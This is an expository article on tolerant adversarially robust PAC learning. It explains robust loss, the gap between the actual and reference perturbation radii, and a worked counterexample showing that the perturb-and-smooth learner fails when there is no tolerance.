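# Tolerance in adversarially robust PAC learning: why guarantees for smoothing-based classifiers need a gap between two perturbation radii

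## What does adversarially robust PAC learning ask of a learner?

Adversarially robust PAC learning is a branch of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a program can generalise from examples. It extends ordinary PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning to classifiers that must give the right answer even after somebody has slightly altered the input. Its central question is how many labelled examples an algorithm needs to find such a classifier. In the tolerant version, which Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2023), the classifier must withstand alterations up to one size, while the benchmark it has to match is set using alterations up to a slightly larger size.

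### Ordinary PAC learning

Let X be a set of possible inputs, such as medical images, and let there be two labels, where 1 means that the image shows a certain abnormality and 0 that it does not. An unknown probability distribution P generates pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The learner receives a sample S of m independent draws from P and outputs a classifier, a function h from X to {0, 1}. The ordinary loss of h on a pair (x, y) is 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. The expected loss L(h) is the average of this loss over P, which is the probability that h gets a fresh example wrong. The learner cannot compute L(h) because it does not know P, but it can compute the empirical loss, which is the average over S.

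Nobody can promise a small L(h) for every P, since the labels might be coin flips. The theory therefore fixes a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers such as all neural networks of some given architecture, and compares the learner with the best member of H. Write L(H) for the smallest expected loss in the class (strictly, the infimum). A learner A PAC-learns H if there is a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every permitted P and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, a sample of at least that size gives

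L(A(S)) ≤ L(H) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the "approximately", the excess loss that the user will put up with, and δ is the "probably", the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The sample size may depend on ε, δ and H. It may not depend on P.

Which distributions are permitted depends on the setting. The realizable setting permits only distributions with L(H) = 0, meaning that some hypothesis in H makes no errors, or that a sequence of hypotheses in H has error approaching zero. The agnostic setting permits every distribution, and the learner's error must then come close to L(H), which may be high.

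The obvious learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses a hypothesis in H with the smallest empirical loss. Whether ERM works depends on how rich H is. The standard measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v, the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. H is PAC-learnable exactly when v is finite.

One example is the class of thresholds on the real line. For each number t, the hypothesis h_t labels every x ≤ t as 1 and every x > t as 0. A single point can receive either label, depending on t. No threshold gives 0 to a and 1 to b when a < b, so two points cannot receive every combination of labels, and therefore v = 1.

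ERM learns this class in the realizable setting. Suppose the true labels come from a threshold at t₀. ERM returns some t between the rightmost sample point with label 1 and the leftmost with label 0, so it errs only on inputs between t and t₀. Its expected loss exceeds ε only if the whole sample missed a stretch of probability ε just to the left of t₀, or a similar stretch just to the right. All m examples miss a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance of missing one stretch or the other is then at most 2e^(−εm), which falls to δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 74 examples, whatever P is.

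For a general class the classical sample sizes have the same shape, with v added:

- realizable setting: of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε
- agnostic setting: of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε²

Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 thus multiplies the realizable sample size by ten and the agnostic sample size by a hundred. No learner can improve on these sizes by more than a constant factor for any class of three or more hypotheses, according to *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026). ERM attains the agnostic size. In the realizable setting, its standard bound has an extra factor of log(1/ε) on v. Hanneke (2015) constructed the first learner without this factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*.

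Uniform convergence is the usual explanation for ERM's success. With enough examples, the empirical loss is close to the expected loss for every hypothesis in H at once, so the hypothesis with the lowest empirical loss has an expected loss close to the best in H. Finite v guarantees uniform convergence for the ordinary loss but not for the robust loss.

### Adversarial examples

A small expected loss guarantees good average performance only on inputs drawn from P, and an altered input need not resemble any of them. From 2013 onwards, Szegedy and colleagues, among others, showed that accurate image classifiers would change their output after a change to the image too slight for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) date research on the problem back more than two decades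 and describe its spread from images to voice recognition, reinforcement learning and the jailbreak prompts now used against language models. Stronger attacks later broke many of the proposed defences. Hanneke and Shaeiri judge adversarial training to be the most successful defence in practice. In this method, developers fit a model to its training examples together with adversarial perturbations of them.

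### Perturbation types and robust loss

Adversarially robust PAC learning specifies what the adversary may do through a perturbation type U, which assigns to each input x the set U(x) of points that the adversary may put in its place. Usually U(x) is a ball, the set of all points within distance r of x for some measure of distance on X. For images, measuring distance by the largest change to any single pixel lets the adversary alter every pixel, but only slightly, while counting the pixels that differ lets it change a few pixels by any amount. Researchers have also tried other perturbations, such as rotations, shifts and a little added fog or snow.

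Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) gave an early version of the model in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*. In their example, a program uses an employee's record to decide on a bonus, and a manager can round the recorded working hours up or down. Each input in their model has a limited number of corrupted versions, and the adversary picks one after seeing the input. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) gave the general form in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, where U(x) can be any non-empty set, finite or infinite. In both models the learner knows U and trains on a clean sample. The adversary acts only at test time, so this differs from learning on poisoned data.

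The robust loss of h on (x, y) is 1 if h gives the wrong label to at least one point of U(x), and 0 if it labels every one of them y. In symbols,

ℓ^U(h, x, y) = max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Some papers call this the adversarial loss. When U(x) is a ball around x, there are two ways to incur it. The classifier may be wrong at x itself, or it may be right at x and change its label somewhere within distance r.

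The expected robust loss L^U(h) is the average of ℓ^U over P, and L^U(H) is the smallest value that any hypothesis in H achieves. The requirement on a robust learner then reads like the ordinary one with the loss exchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

L^U(A(S)) ≤ L^U(H) + ε.

This definition is non-tolerant because the same U appears on both sides. The realizable setting now includes only distributions with L^U(H) = 0, while the agnostic setting still includes all distributions. If U(x) contains only x, the adversary cannot change x, and the definition reduces to ordinary PAC learning.

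### A worked example on the line

Let P put probability 0.1 on each of ten points. Five have label 1 and lie at −3, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. The other five have label 0 and lie at 2.2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 5. The adversary may move a point by up to r = 1 in either direction.

The threshold at t = 0 classifies all ten points correctly, so its ordinary error is 0. But four points with label 1, at −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, lie within distance 1 of the threshold, so the adversary can push them across it. For example, it can move −0.8 to 0.2. It can move −3 only as far as −2, and 2.2 only as far as 1.2, so the other six points stay correctly classified. The expected robust loss is therefore 0.4.

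The threshold at t = 1 also has an ordinary error of 0, and its robust loss is 0 because an adversary can move −0.2 only as far as 0.8 and 2.2 only as far as 1.2. On a sample that contains all ten points, ERM can return either t = 0 or t = 1, since every threshold from −0.2 up to (but not including) 2.2 has empirical loss 0. But only those from 0.8 up to 1.2 are robust at radius 1.

| Threshold t | Ordinary error | Robust error, r = 1 | Robust error, r = 1.5 |
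|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At radius 1.5, in the last column, the two groups of points are too close together for any threshold to protect them all, so the benchmark, the lowest robust loss in the class, is 0.2. Here L(H) = 0 while L^U(H) = 0.2, which shows that a distribution can be realizable for ordinary loss but not for robust loss. How demanding the requirement is also depends a good deal on the radius. With ε = 0.05, a learner would meet it at radius 1.5 with a robust loss of 0.25 but fail it at radius 1 with a robust loss of 0.06.

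### Robust ERM, and learners that leave the class

The natural fix is robust ERM, which chooses a hypothesis in H with the smallest robust loss on the training sample. In the example, it would choose a threshold between 0.8 and 1.2. Adversarial training is roughly an attempt to do robust ERM with neural networks, but it is not guaranteed to find the true minimum.

Robust ERM is a proper learner, meaning that it always outputs a member of H. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote over several hypotheses, which often lies outside H. This is allowed because the output only has to compete with the best member of H. Improper learners offer little advantage in ordinary PAC learning, where ERM is proper and already close to optimal. In robust learning, however, Montasser and colleagues found classes with v = 1 on which every proper learner fails, while improper learners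 succeed on every class of finite VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri showed in 2026 that improper learners can do this with sample sizes of the classical order.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites experiments from 2018 in which adversarial training produced models with low robust loss on the training data but high robust loss on new data. One would expect this gap if uniform convergence fails for robust loss.

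### Infinitely many points to check

Robust loss involves a maximum over every point of U(x), and a ball in Euclidean space has infinitely many. In the line example, a learner can still compute the robust loss exactly by checking two points, because a threshold that errs anywhere in the interval from x − r to x + r also errs at one of its ends. More generally, if no U(x) has more than k points, the robust losses of the hypotheses in H form a class whose VC dimension is at most of order v log k, and robust ERM works with a modestly larger sample. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved this bound, and Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner rely on it in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025). The bound is vacuous when U(x) is a ball, because k is then infinite.

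This is more than a weakness of the bound. Montasser and colleagues describe a class built roughly as follows. There are n points, all with label 0, placed so far apart that the balls around them do not overlap. H contains one hypothesis for each subset of these points. That hypothesis gives label 1 to one location inside the ball of each point in its subset, and label 0 everywhere else. No two hypotheses give label 1 to the same location, so no pair of locations can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension of H is at most 1. Yet the robust losses on the n points take all 2^n possible patterns, one for each subset. Since n is arbitrary, the VC dimension of the robust losses can be arbitrarily large even when v = 1.

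All these hypotheses also agree on the training data, since each gives label 0 to all n points. They differ only at locations that no training example occupies. A learner might try to find those locations by drawing random points from each ball. If a classifier is wrong on one thousandth of a ball, a hundred random draws from that ball will all miss the bad region about 90% of the time. If it is wrong at a single location, the adversary can still exploit the error, but random draws from a Euclidean ball will miss that location with probability 1, however many the learner makes.

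## What does the tolerance parameter change in the definition?

Tolerant learning still evaluates the learner's output under the perturbation type U, but it evaluates the benchmark under a larger perturbation type V. The tolerance parameter γ measures how much larger V is than U.

### The tolerant requirement

Let U(x) lie inside V(x) for every input x. A learner A tolerantly PAC-learns H if, for every permitted distribution P and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, a large enough sample gives

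L^U(A(S)) ≤ L^V(H) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. In their 2023 paper, Ashtiani and colleagues call U the actual perturbation type and V the reference perturbation type. Setting V = U recovers the non-tolerant definition.

Usually both types are balls. U(x) is the closed ball of radius r around x, and V(x) is the closed ball of radius R = (1+γ)r, where γ > 0. Write L^s for the expected robust loss when the adversary may move a point by up to s. The requirement becomes

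L^r(A(S)) ≤ L^R(H) + ε.

With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, for example, the output must withstand perturbations of up to 0.5, and the benchmark is the best loss in H against perturbations of up to 0.6. The definition requires a learner for every choice of r and γ, and the learner is given both values. The sample size may depend on γ but not on r, so changing units from metres to centimetres does not change the number of examples.

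*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to regions of any shape by letting V(x) contain every point within a fixed distance of U(x). Its γ is that distance, not a ratio. For example, a distance of 0.1 around a ball of radius 0.5 corresponds to a relative gap of 0.2.

A distribution is tolerantly realizable if L^V(H) = 0, meaning that H achieves zero robust loss even at the larger radius. The requirement is then L^U(A(S)) ≤ ε, the same as in the non-tolerant realizable setting. But tolerance permits fewer distributions, because the non-tolerant setting also admits those with L^U(H) = 0 and L^V(H) > 0. In the realizable case, tolerance is therefore an extra assumption that the data leave more room around the decision boundary than the adversary can use. In the agnostic setting, the gap instead weakens the requirement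 on the output.

### Starting from the larger radius

A user may care about the larger radius R and treat r as the concession. Since r = R/(1+γ), the requirement is then

L^(R/(1+γ))(A(S)) ≤ L^R(H) + ε.

This is the same inequality. The benchmark is now exactly the non-tolerant one for radius R, but the output is robust only at a radius smaller than R by a fraction γ/(1+γ). With R = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, the output is robust at 0.5, one sixth less than R.

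Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, define tolerant learning this way, with a fixed benchmark and a smaller perturbation set for the output. They also divide relaxations of robust learning into those that soften the loss and those that make the learner compete against a stronger notion of robustness, and they put tolerance in the second group. For balls, the two descriptions differ only in which radius the user names first.

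### Every non-tolerant learner is a tolerant learner

An adversary limited to U has no move that an adversary with V lacks. Therefore L^U(h) ≤ L^V(h) for every classifier h, inside H or outside it, and L^U(H) ≤ L^V(H). The rest takes two lines:

- If A is a non-tolerant learner for U, then L^U(A(S)) ≤ L^U(H) + ε ≤ L^V(H) + ε.
- If A is a non-tolerant learner for V, then L^U(A(S)) ≤ L^V(A(S)) ≤ L^V(H) + ε.

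The sample size stays the same. The argument also covers the realizable case, because a distribution with L^V(H) = 0 also has L^U(H) = 0. Combining the two lines shows that a learner for any radius between r and R is also a tolerant learner. Tolerant learning therefore never needs more examples than non-tolerant learning at any of these radii. The open questions are whether it needs fewer and whether simpler algorithms can do it.

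### The slack

How much the tolerant requirement gives away depends on the distribution. In their 2025 paper, Ashtiani and colleagues measure this with the slack

ξ = L^V(H) − L^U(H),

which is never negative. Substituting it into the definition gives

L^U(A(S)) ≤ L^U(H) + ξ + ε.

More data can reduce ε, but it cannot reduce ξ, which depends only on H, P and the two perturbation types.

The slack is zero whenever the best hypothesis has the same robust error at radius R as at radius r. This holds for every tolerantly realizable distribution, and it can also hold when the benchmark is high. In the ten-point example, with r = 1.5 and γ = 0.05, the benchmark is 0.2 at both radius 1.5 and radius 1.575. The slack is therefore 0, and the tolerant requirement on that distribution is identical to the non-tolerant one.

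At the other extreme, the guarantee can be vacuous. Let H contain only the threshold at 0.5, which labels every x ≤ 0.5 as 1, and let P put all its mass on the point 0 with label 1. At r = 0.5, the closed ball around 0 reaches the threshold but does not cross it, so the robust loss is 0. At any larger radius, the ball crosses the threshold and the loss is 1. The slack is therefore 1 for every positive γ, so every classifier satisfies the requirement.

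Such jumps cannot happen at many radii, because the benchmark L^s(H) never falls as s grows and always stays between 0 and 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this to prove a lemma. Let g(s) be the best robust loss when every region grows by a distance s, for s from 0 to some maximum D. If s is drawn at random between α and D, the average rise from g(s − α) to g(s) is at most α/(D − α), because the contributions from the middle of the range cancel and only a stretch of length α at each end remains. If α is D/101, the average rise is at most 0.01, so the probability of a rise of more than 0.1 is at most 10%.

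Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove the lemma for losses on the training sample, but the proof uses only that g is bounded and never decreases, so the lemma also applies to the expected loss. However, the lemma is about random radii, so it gives no guarantee to a user whose chosen r lies just below a jump.

### A worked example

Take the class of all thresholds again, and let P put its mass on four points:

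- −2 with label 1, mass 0.45
- −0.55 with label 1, mass 0.05
- 0.55 with label 0, mass 0.05
- 2 with label 0, mass 0.45

The actual radius is r = 0.5. A threshold t protects −0.55 at radius s if t ≥ −0.55 + s, and it protects 0.55 if t < 0.55 − s. At s = 0.5, any t with −0.05 ≤ t < 0.05 protects both of these points and the outer points, so L^U(H) = 0. Both conditions can hold only if s < 0.55, which means γ < 0.1. For larger γ, the best threshold leaves one of the inner points unprotected.

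| Tolerance γ | Reference radius R | Benchmark L^V(H) | Slack ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | below 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 up to 1.55 | 0.55 up to 1.275 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.55 up to 3 | 1.275 up to 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 or more | 2 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Each range includes its lower end and excludes its upper end.)

Suppose ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.05, a threshold satisfies the tolerant requirement only if it lies between −0.05 and 0.05, just as in the non-tolerant case. With γ = 0.2, the limit on the robust loss rises to 0.06, and the threshold at t = 0.3 also satisfies the requirement, although an adversary at radius 0.5 can push the point 0.55 across it. With γ = 3, the limit is 0.51. A classifier that gives label 1 to every input has a robust loss of 0.5, so a learner can meet the guarantee without using the data.

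### Was the radius arbitrary in the first place?

The main argument for tolerance is that users rarely know the right radius. People may agree that a small change to an image should not alter its label but disagree on what counts as small. Ashtiani and colleagues write that the non-tolerant learner has to come arbitrarily close to a target that was "picked somewhat arbitrarily to begin with". A user who would be equally happy with any radius between r and (1+γ)r has little reason to insist on the exact benchmark at r.

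This argument is persuasive, but indifference between radii supports a slightly stronger requirement than the tolerant definition. An indifferent user should accept a classifier that meets the non-tolerant requirement at some radius s in the range, with both the classifier's error and the benchmark measured at s. The tolerant definition tests the classifier at the smallest radius, where the test is easiest, and sets the benchmark at the largest radius, where it is easiest to match. A classifier can therefore satisfy the tolerant definition while failing the non-tolerant requirement at every radius in the range.

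The worked example shows how, with γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. Start from the threshold at 0.3 and change its label to 0 at the single location −1.07, which is 0.52 away from −0.55. At radius 0.5 the robust loss is 0.05, within the tolerant limit of 0.06. But the non-tolerant requirement fails throughout:

- From 0.5 to just under 0.55, the benchmark is 0 and the classifier's loss is at least 0.05.
- From 0.55 to 0.6, the benchmark is 0.05 and the classifier's loss is 0.1, because the adversary can now also move −0.55 to −1.07.

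This altered classifier is not a threshold, but an improper learner may output it. Its loss at r exceeds the best possible by at most ξ + ε, so when ξ is small, the difference between the two requirements hardly matters.

### Is γ any less arbitrary than r?

A sceptic can object that choosing γ = 0.1 over 0.09 is as arbitrary as choosing r = 0.5 over 0.52, and in the worked example the choice of γ determines whether the slack is 0.05 or 0.

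The radius r describes what an attacker can do, and a radius that is too small leaves real attacks uncovered. The tolerance parameter γ is more like ε, in that smaller is always better and a user can choose the smallest value the available data will support. The definition requires a learner for every γ > 0, so it does not fix a particular value.

This reply depends on how many examples a small γ requires, which varies greatly between algorithms, and on whether the slack tends to 0 as γ does. The slack stayed at 1 for the class with a single threshold. But a bounded function that never decreases can have only countably many jumps, and at every other radius the slack tends to 0. A user would therefore have to be unlucky to choose a radius where shrinking γ does not help. However, the user cannot work out from this argument how small γ must be, because ξ depends on the unknown distribution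 P.

### An adversary whose aim is slightly off

Ashtiani and colleagues suggest another motivation, in which the adversary is imprecise. The adversary chooses a point z in U(x), but random noise then moves z to a uniformly random point z′ in W(z), the ball of radius γr around z. The classifier has to label z′, which may be as far as (1+γ)r from x.

The model borrows from smoothed analysis, which studies algorithms that are slow on worst-case inputs but fast once a little random noise is added to those inputs. There is a precedent in online learning, where an adversary may choose the sequence of examples. The learner there needs finite Littlestone dimension, not just finite VC dimension. Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure of richness that is infinite even for thresholds on the line. Adding noise to the adversary's choices makes finite VC dimension sufficient again. Ashtiani and colleagues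 say that learning against the jittered adversary is "exactly the problem of tolerantly robust learning".

"Exactly" looks too strong. A natural definition of the jittered loss of h at (x, y) is the highest probability, over the adversary's choices of z, that h mislabels z′. In the worked example with γ = 0.2, the noise has radius 0.1. If the threshold is at 0, the adversary moves −0.55 as far right as it can, to −0.05, and the noise spreads it evenly between −0.15 and 0.05. A quarter of that interval lies beyond the threshold. By symmetry, the same holds for 0.55, so the expected jittered loss is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and no other threshold does better. The robust benchmarks are 0 at radius 0.5 and 0.05 at radius 0.6, so the jittered benchmark matches neither.

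The difference can be much larger. In the class that Montasser and colleagues built, the hypotheses make errors only at isolated points. Random noise misses these points, so the errors count fully toward the robust loss but add nothing to the jittered loss.

There is still a real connection in one direction, and it runs through smoothing. Let the smoothed version of h give each point z the majority label of h over W(z). If the smoothed version mislabels some z in U(x), then h is wrong on at least half of W(z), and its jittered loss at x is at least 1/2. Averaging over P gives

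L^U(smoothed h) ≤ 2 × (expected jittered loss of h).

The jittered loss of h also never exceeds its robust loss at the larger radius, because z′ always lies in V(x). The best jittered loss in H is therefore 0 on a tolerantly realizable distribution. In this setting, smoothing the output of a learner that achieves jittered loss ε/2 gives a tolerant learner. In the agnostic setting, the same argument gives only the bound 2L^V(H) + 2ε, which is weaker than the tolerant requirement.

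### Relaxations that resemble tolerance

Researchers have relaxed robust learning in several other ways, and the vocabulary overlaps confusingly.

| Requirement | Loss of the learner's output | Limit on that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Non-tolerant | robust loss at r | best robust loss at r, plus ε |
| Tolerant | robust loss at r | best robust loss at (1+γ)r, plus ε |
| Probabilistic | chance that more than a share ρ of the ball is wrong | best such chance in H, plus ε |
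| Multiplicative | robust loss at r | α times the best robust loss at r, plus ε |
| Halfspaces with a margin | robust loss at (1−ν)R | α times the best robust loss at R, plus ε |

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare perturbations. They put a probability distribution on the ball, such as the uniform one, and their probabilistic loss counts an example as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a share ρ of the perturbations. They call ρ a "tolerance level", but it is unrelated to γ. In the worked example, the threshold at 0.06 mislabels 1% of the ball of radius 0.5 around the point 0.55. With ρ = 0.02, its probabilistic loss is 0, while its robust loss is 0.05. In tolerant learning, a classifier still incurs a loss at x if it mislabels any point of U(x).

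For every ρ below 1, Raman and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the probabilistic loss, even with ordinary balls and uniform perturbations. The relaxation therefore cannot, for proper learners in general, bring the sample complexity down to that of ordinary ERM, as Robey and colleagues report it does. Raman and colleagues restore learnability by letting the output err on a share ρ of each ball while allowing the benchmark only a smaller share ρ*. Minimizing the empirical loss at level ρ* then works for every class of finite VC dimension, with a sample size that grows roughly as v/((ρ − ρ*)²ε²). So a gap between the allowed shares of errors can help even when the output and the benchmark use the same radius.

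**Multiplicative guarantees.** Some learners guarantee a robust loss of at most α·L^U(H) + ε for a constant α > 1. Ashtiani and colleagues describe an earlier semi-supervised learner, which also uses unlabelled examples, with α = 3. The extra allowance, (α − 1)·L^U(H), is 0 when the benchmark is 0 and grows with it. The slack ξ does not depend on the benchmark in this way, so either guarantee can be stronger. In the worked example with γ = 0.2, the factor-3 limit is ε and the tolerant limit is 0.05 + ε. In the ten-point example with r = 1.5 and γ = 0.05, the factor-3 limit is 0.6 + ε, which even a constant classifier meets, while the tolerant limit is 0.2 + ε. A guarantee can also combine a constant factor with tolerance, as in the agnostic semi-supervised learner that Ashtiani and colleagues propose.

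**Halfspaces with a margin.** A halfspace is a classifier that splits the space with a flat boundary and gives each side one label. It is correct with a margin of R on a point if it labels the point correctly and the point is more than R from the boundary. This is equivalent to being robust at radius R, because the adversary's best move is straight towards the boundary. Results about margins are therefore also results about robustness, and some of them used two radii before anyone defined tolerant PAC learning.

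In *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019) compare the output's ordinary error with the best error at margin R. They remark that, after small changes to the constants, the guarantee also covers the output's error at margin 0.99R, which corresponds to a tolerance γ of about 0.01. They use γ for the margin itself, so their γ corresponds to the reference radius. In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) explicitly measure the output's robust error at the smaller radius (1 − ν)R and allow it to be at most α times the best error at R, plus ε. A ν of 0.1 corresponds to a γ of about 0.11. If α were 1, this would be the tolerant requirement for halfspaces.

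They used the gap to reduce running time. Robust agnostic learning of halfspaces needs about as many examples as ordinary agnostic learning, but known hardness results rule out efficient algorithms without the relaxations. For data in the unit ball and distances in the Euclidean norm, with ν = 0.1 and α = 1.1, their algorithm runs in time 2^(O(1/R²)) times a polynomial in d/ε. Ashtiani and colleagues introduced the gap for arbitrary classes of finite VC dimension, where the obstacles were the number of examples and the complexity of the learner.

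## Why does a smoothing-based learner fail when there is no tolerance?

Perturb-and-smooth is a method for turning an ordinary learner, which ignores the adversary, into a robust one. It trains the learner on randomly perturbed data, then smooths the resulting classifier by taking a majority vote over nearby points. Developers now use majority votes to certify the robustness of neural networks, and Ashtiani and colleagues trace training on randomly perturbed samples back to a handwriting recogniser of 1996. As far as they knew in 2023, nobody had proved a PAC guarantee for an algorithm that used either step. They showed that without tolerance, perturb-and-smooth can fail on a distribution with just two points and a class with v = 1.

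### The method step by step

The algorithm receives a training sample, the radius r and an ordinary PAC learner for H, such as ERM. It then does the following:

1. For each training example (x, y), it draws a random point x′ from a ball around x and gives x′ the label y.
2. It runs the ordinary learner once on the perturbed examples, which yields a classifier h.
3. It outputs the smoothed classifier h̄, which gives each point z the majority label of h over a small region W(z) around z.

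In symbols, if z′ is a uniformly random point of W(z), then

h̄(z) = 1 if P(h(z′) = 1) ≥ 1/2, and h̄(z) = 0 otherwise,

so ties go to label 1. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, show that for symmetric noise this amounts to a convolution followed by rounding. Roughly speaking, smoothing blurs the classifier and then turns every grey value back into 0 or 1.

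The vote removes small, isolated errors. Suppose h should give label 0 to a long stretch of the line but gives label 1 to the interval from 3 to 3.01 inside it. If W(z) extends 0.1 to either side of z, the bad interval fills at most 5% of any W(z), so h̄ gives label 0 throughout the stretch. Smoothing also removes errors at single points, such as those in the class that Montasser and colleagues built. The smoothed classifier may lie outside H, which makes perturb-and-smooth an improper learner.

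In the tolerant version of the algorithm, the balls in step 1 have radius (1+γ)r and the smoothing regions in step 3 have radius γr. Setting γ = 0 gives perturbations of radius r and no smoothing. But a user could choose some positive smoothing radius w, so a convincing counterexample must work for every w.

### Two points on a line

Let H again be the class of thresholds h_t on the line. Ashtiani and colleagues put half the probability on the point −1 with label 1 and the other half on the point 1 with label 0. The adversary may move a point by any distance less than 1, so the perturbation sets are open balls. The point −1 can go anywhere strictly between −2 and 0, and the point 1 anywhere strictly between 0 and 2. With closed balls, both points could reach 0, and every classifier would have a robust loss of at least 1/2.

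The threshold at t = 0 has a robust loss of 0, so the distribution is realizable and a successful learner must bring its robust loss down to ε. No other threshold does better than 1/2. If t is slightly above 0, the adversary can move the point 1 to a location between 0 and t, where h_t gives the wrong label. If t is slightly below 0, the adversary can do the same with the point −1. A threshold that is off by even a millionth is therefore no more robust than a classifier that gives label 1 to every input, which also has a robust loss of 1/2.

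When perturb-and-smooth runs with a perturbation radius of 1, the perturbed examples are spread evenly between −2 and 2, with label 1 to the left of 0 and label 0 to the right. A threshold t between 0 and 2 mislabels a share t/2 of the right-hand ball, which carries half of the probability, so its ordinary error on perturbed data is t/4. By symmetry, the error is |t|/4 for a threshold on either side of 0.

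Suppose the ordinary learner returns the midpoint between the rightmost perturbed example with label 1 and the leftmost one with label 0. With m examples, this midpoint typically lies about 2/m from 0.

| Perturbed examples | Typical distance of t from 0 | Ordinary error on perturbed data | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

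This learner does very well by the standards of ordinary PAC learning. But the midpoint has zero probability of landing exactly on 0, so the robust loss is 1/2 with probability 1 at every sample size.

Smoothing does not help because it does not move the threshold. Let W(z) be the interval from z − w to z + w. The classifier h_t gives label 1 to at least half of this interval exactly when z ≤ t, so the smoothed version of h_t is h_t itself for every w. An asymmetric interval would shift the threshold by a fixed amount, but the shifted threshold would still equal 0 with probability zero.

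### Average errors and votes at the edge of the ball

Ashtiani and colleagues give this example in one paragraph. The explanation of the failure below, the variants of the example and the version with the gap restored extend their argument and do not come from their paper.

The learner fails partly because a small average error over a ball does not limit the error at its worst point. At t = 0.04, the classifier mislabels 2% of the ball around the point 1, so the loss there is small when training on perturbed data, but the robust loss is at its maximum. In higher dimensions the average is even less informative. If the intervals are replaced with unit balls in three-dimensional space, on either side of a flat boundary that touches both, moving the boundary by 0.04 cuts off a cap with only about 0.12% of one ball's volume. The adversary can still reach that cap.

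The vote is supposed to correct errors of this kind, and it does when z is well inside the ball. With t still at 0.04 and w = 0.1, the smoothing interval at z = 0.1 runs from 0 to 0.2. The classifier wrongly gives label 1 to one fifth of this interval, so the vote correctly goes to label 0.

The vote fails near the edge, where the smoothing region reaches outside the ball. At z = 0.02, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12:

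- From −0.08 to 0, the classifier gives label 1. This is 40% of the interval. It lies in the ball around −1, where label 1 is correct.
- From 0 to 0.04, the classifier also gives label 1. This is 20% of the interval, and here the label is wrong.
- From 0.04 to 0.12, the classifier gives label 0. This is the remaining 40%, and the label is correct.

Label 1 wins with 60% of the vote, although errors cover only a fifth of the interval. The other votes for label 1 come from locations that the adversary cannot reach from the point 1. If the algorithm could restrict the vote to the ball around 1, label 0 would win by two to one. But at test time it receives only z, not the original point x, so it cannot determine where the ball ends.

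### Can a better learner escape?

Ashtiani and colleagues argue that the ordinary learner can set its threshold at 0 only if it receives a perturbed example exactly there, which happens with probability zero. This is not true of every learner. A learner that returned t = 0 whenever that threshold fit the data, and made a sensible choice otherwise, would be a legitimate PAC learner for thresholds and would solve the two-point example every time.

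An unknown shift removes this loophole. The two points are now at s − 1 and s + 1, where s is a random number between 0 and 1, unknown to the learner. Only the threshold at t = s is now robust. The perturbed examples fall evenly between s − 2 and s + 2, and their labels change at s. The values of s that fit a given perturbed sample form an interval and are all equally likely. A robust classifier has to switch from label 1 to label 0 exactly at s, so whatever classifier the algorithm outputs can be robust for at most one of these values, and the chance that s equals that value is zero.

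This is an average over s, and an average of probabilities can be zero only if almost all of them are zero. So for any given algorithm, there is a fixed s at which it fails with probability 1, whatever the sample size. The argument assumes nothing about how the algorithm produces its output, so it rules out every method that sees only perturbed points, including those that smooth, draw many perturbed copies of each example, or combine several classifiers.

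The example allows exactly one robust threshold, which would hardly ever happen with real data. To allow more, we can move the points to −(1+g) and 1+g for some small g > 0 and keep the adversary's radius at 1. Every threshold strictly between −g and g is then robust. The balls no longer touch, so it makes no difference whether they are open or closed.

The midpoint learner still has no guarantee. Its threshold typically lies about 2/m from 0, and it succeeds only if that distance is at most about g, which happens with probability at most mg/2. With 1,000 examples and g = 0.0001, the learner succeeds at most 5% of the time. About 60,000 examples would raise the success rate to 95% for this g, but that many would be too few for a smaller g. PAC learning requires one sample size that works for every permitted distribution, and no such size exists here. The complaint is partly right, however,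 because the midpoint learner eventually succeeds on any fixed distribution with g > 0.

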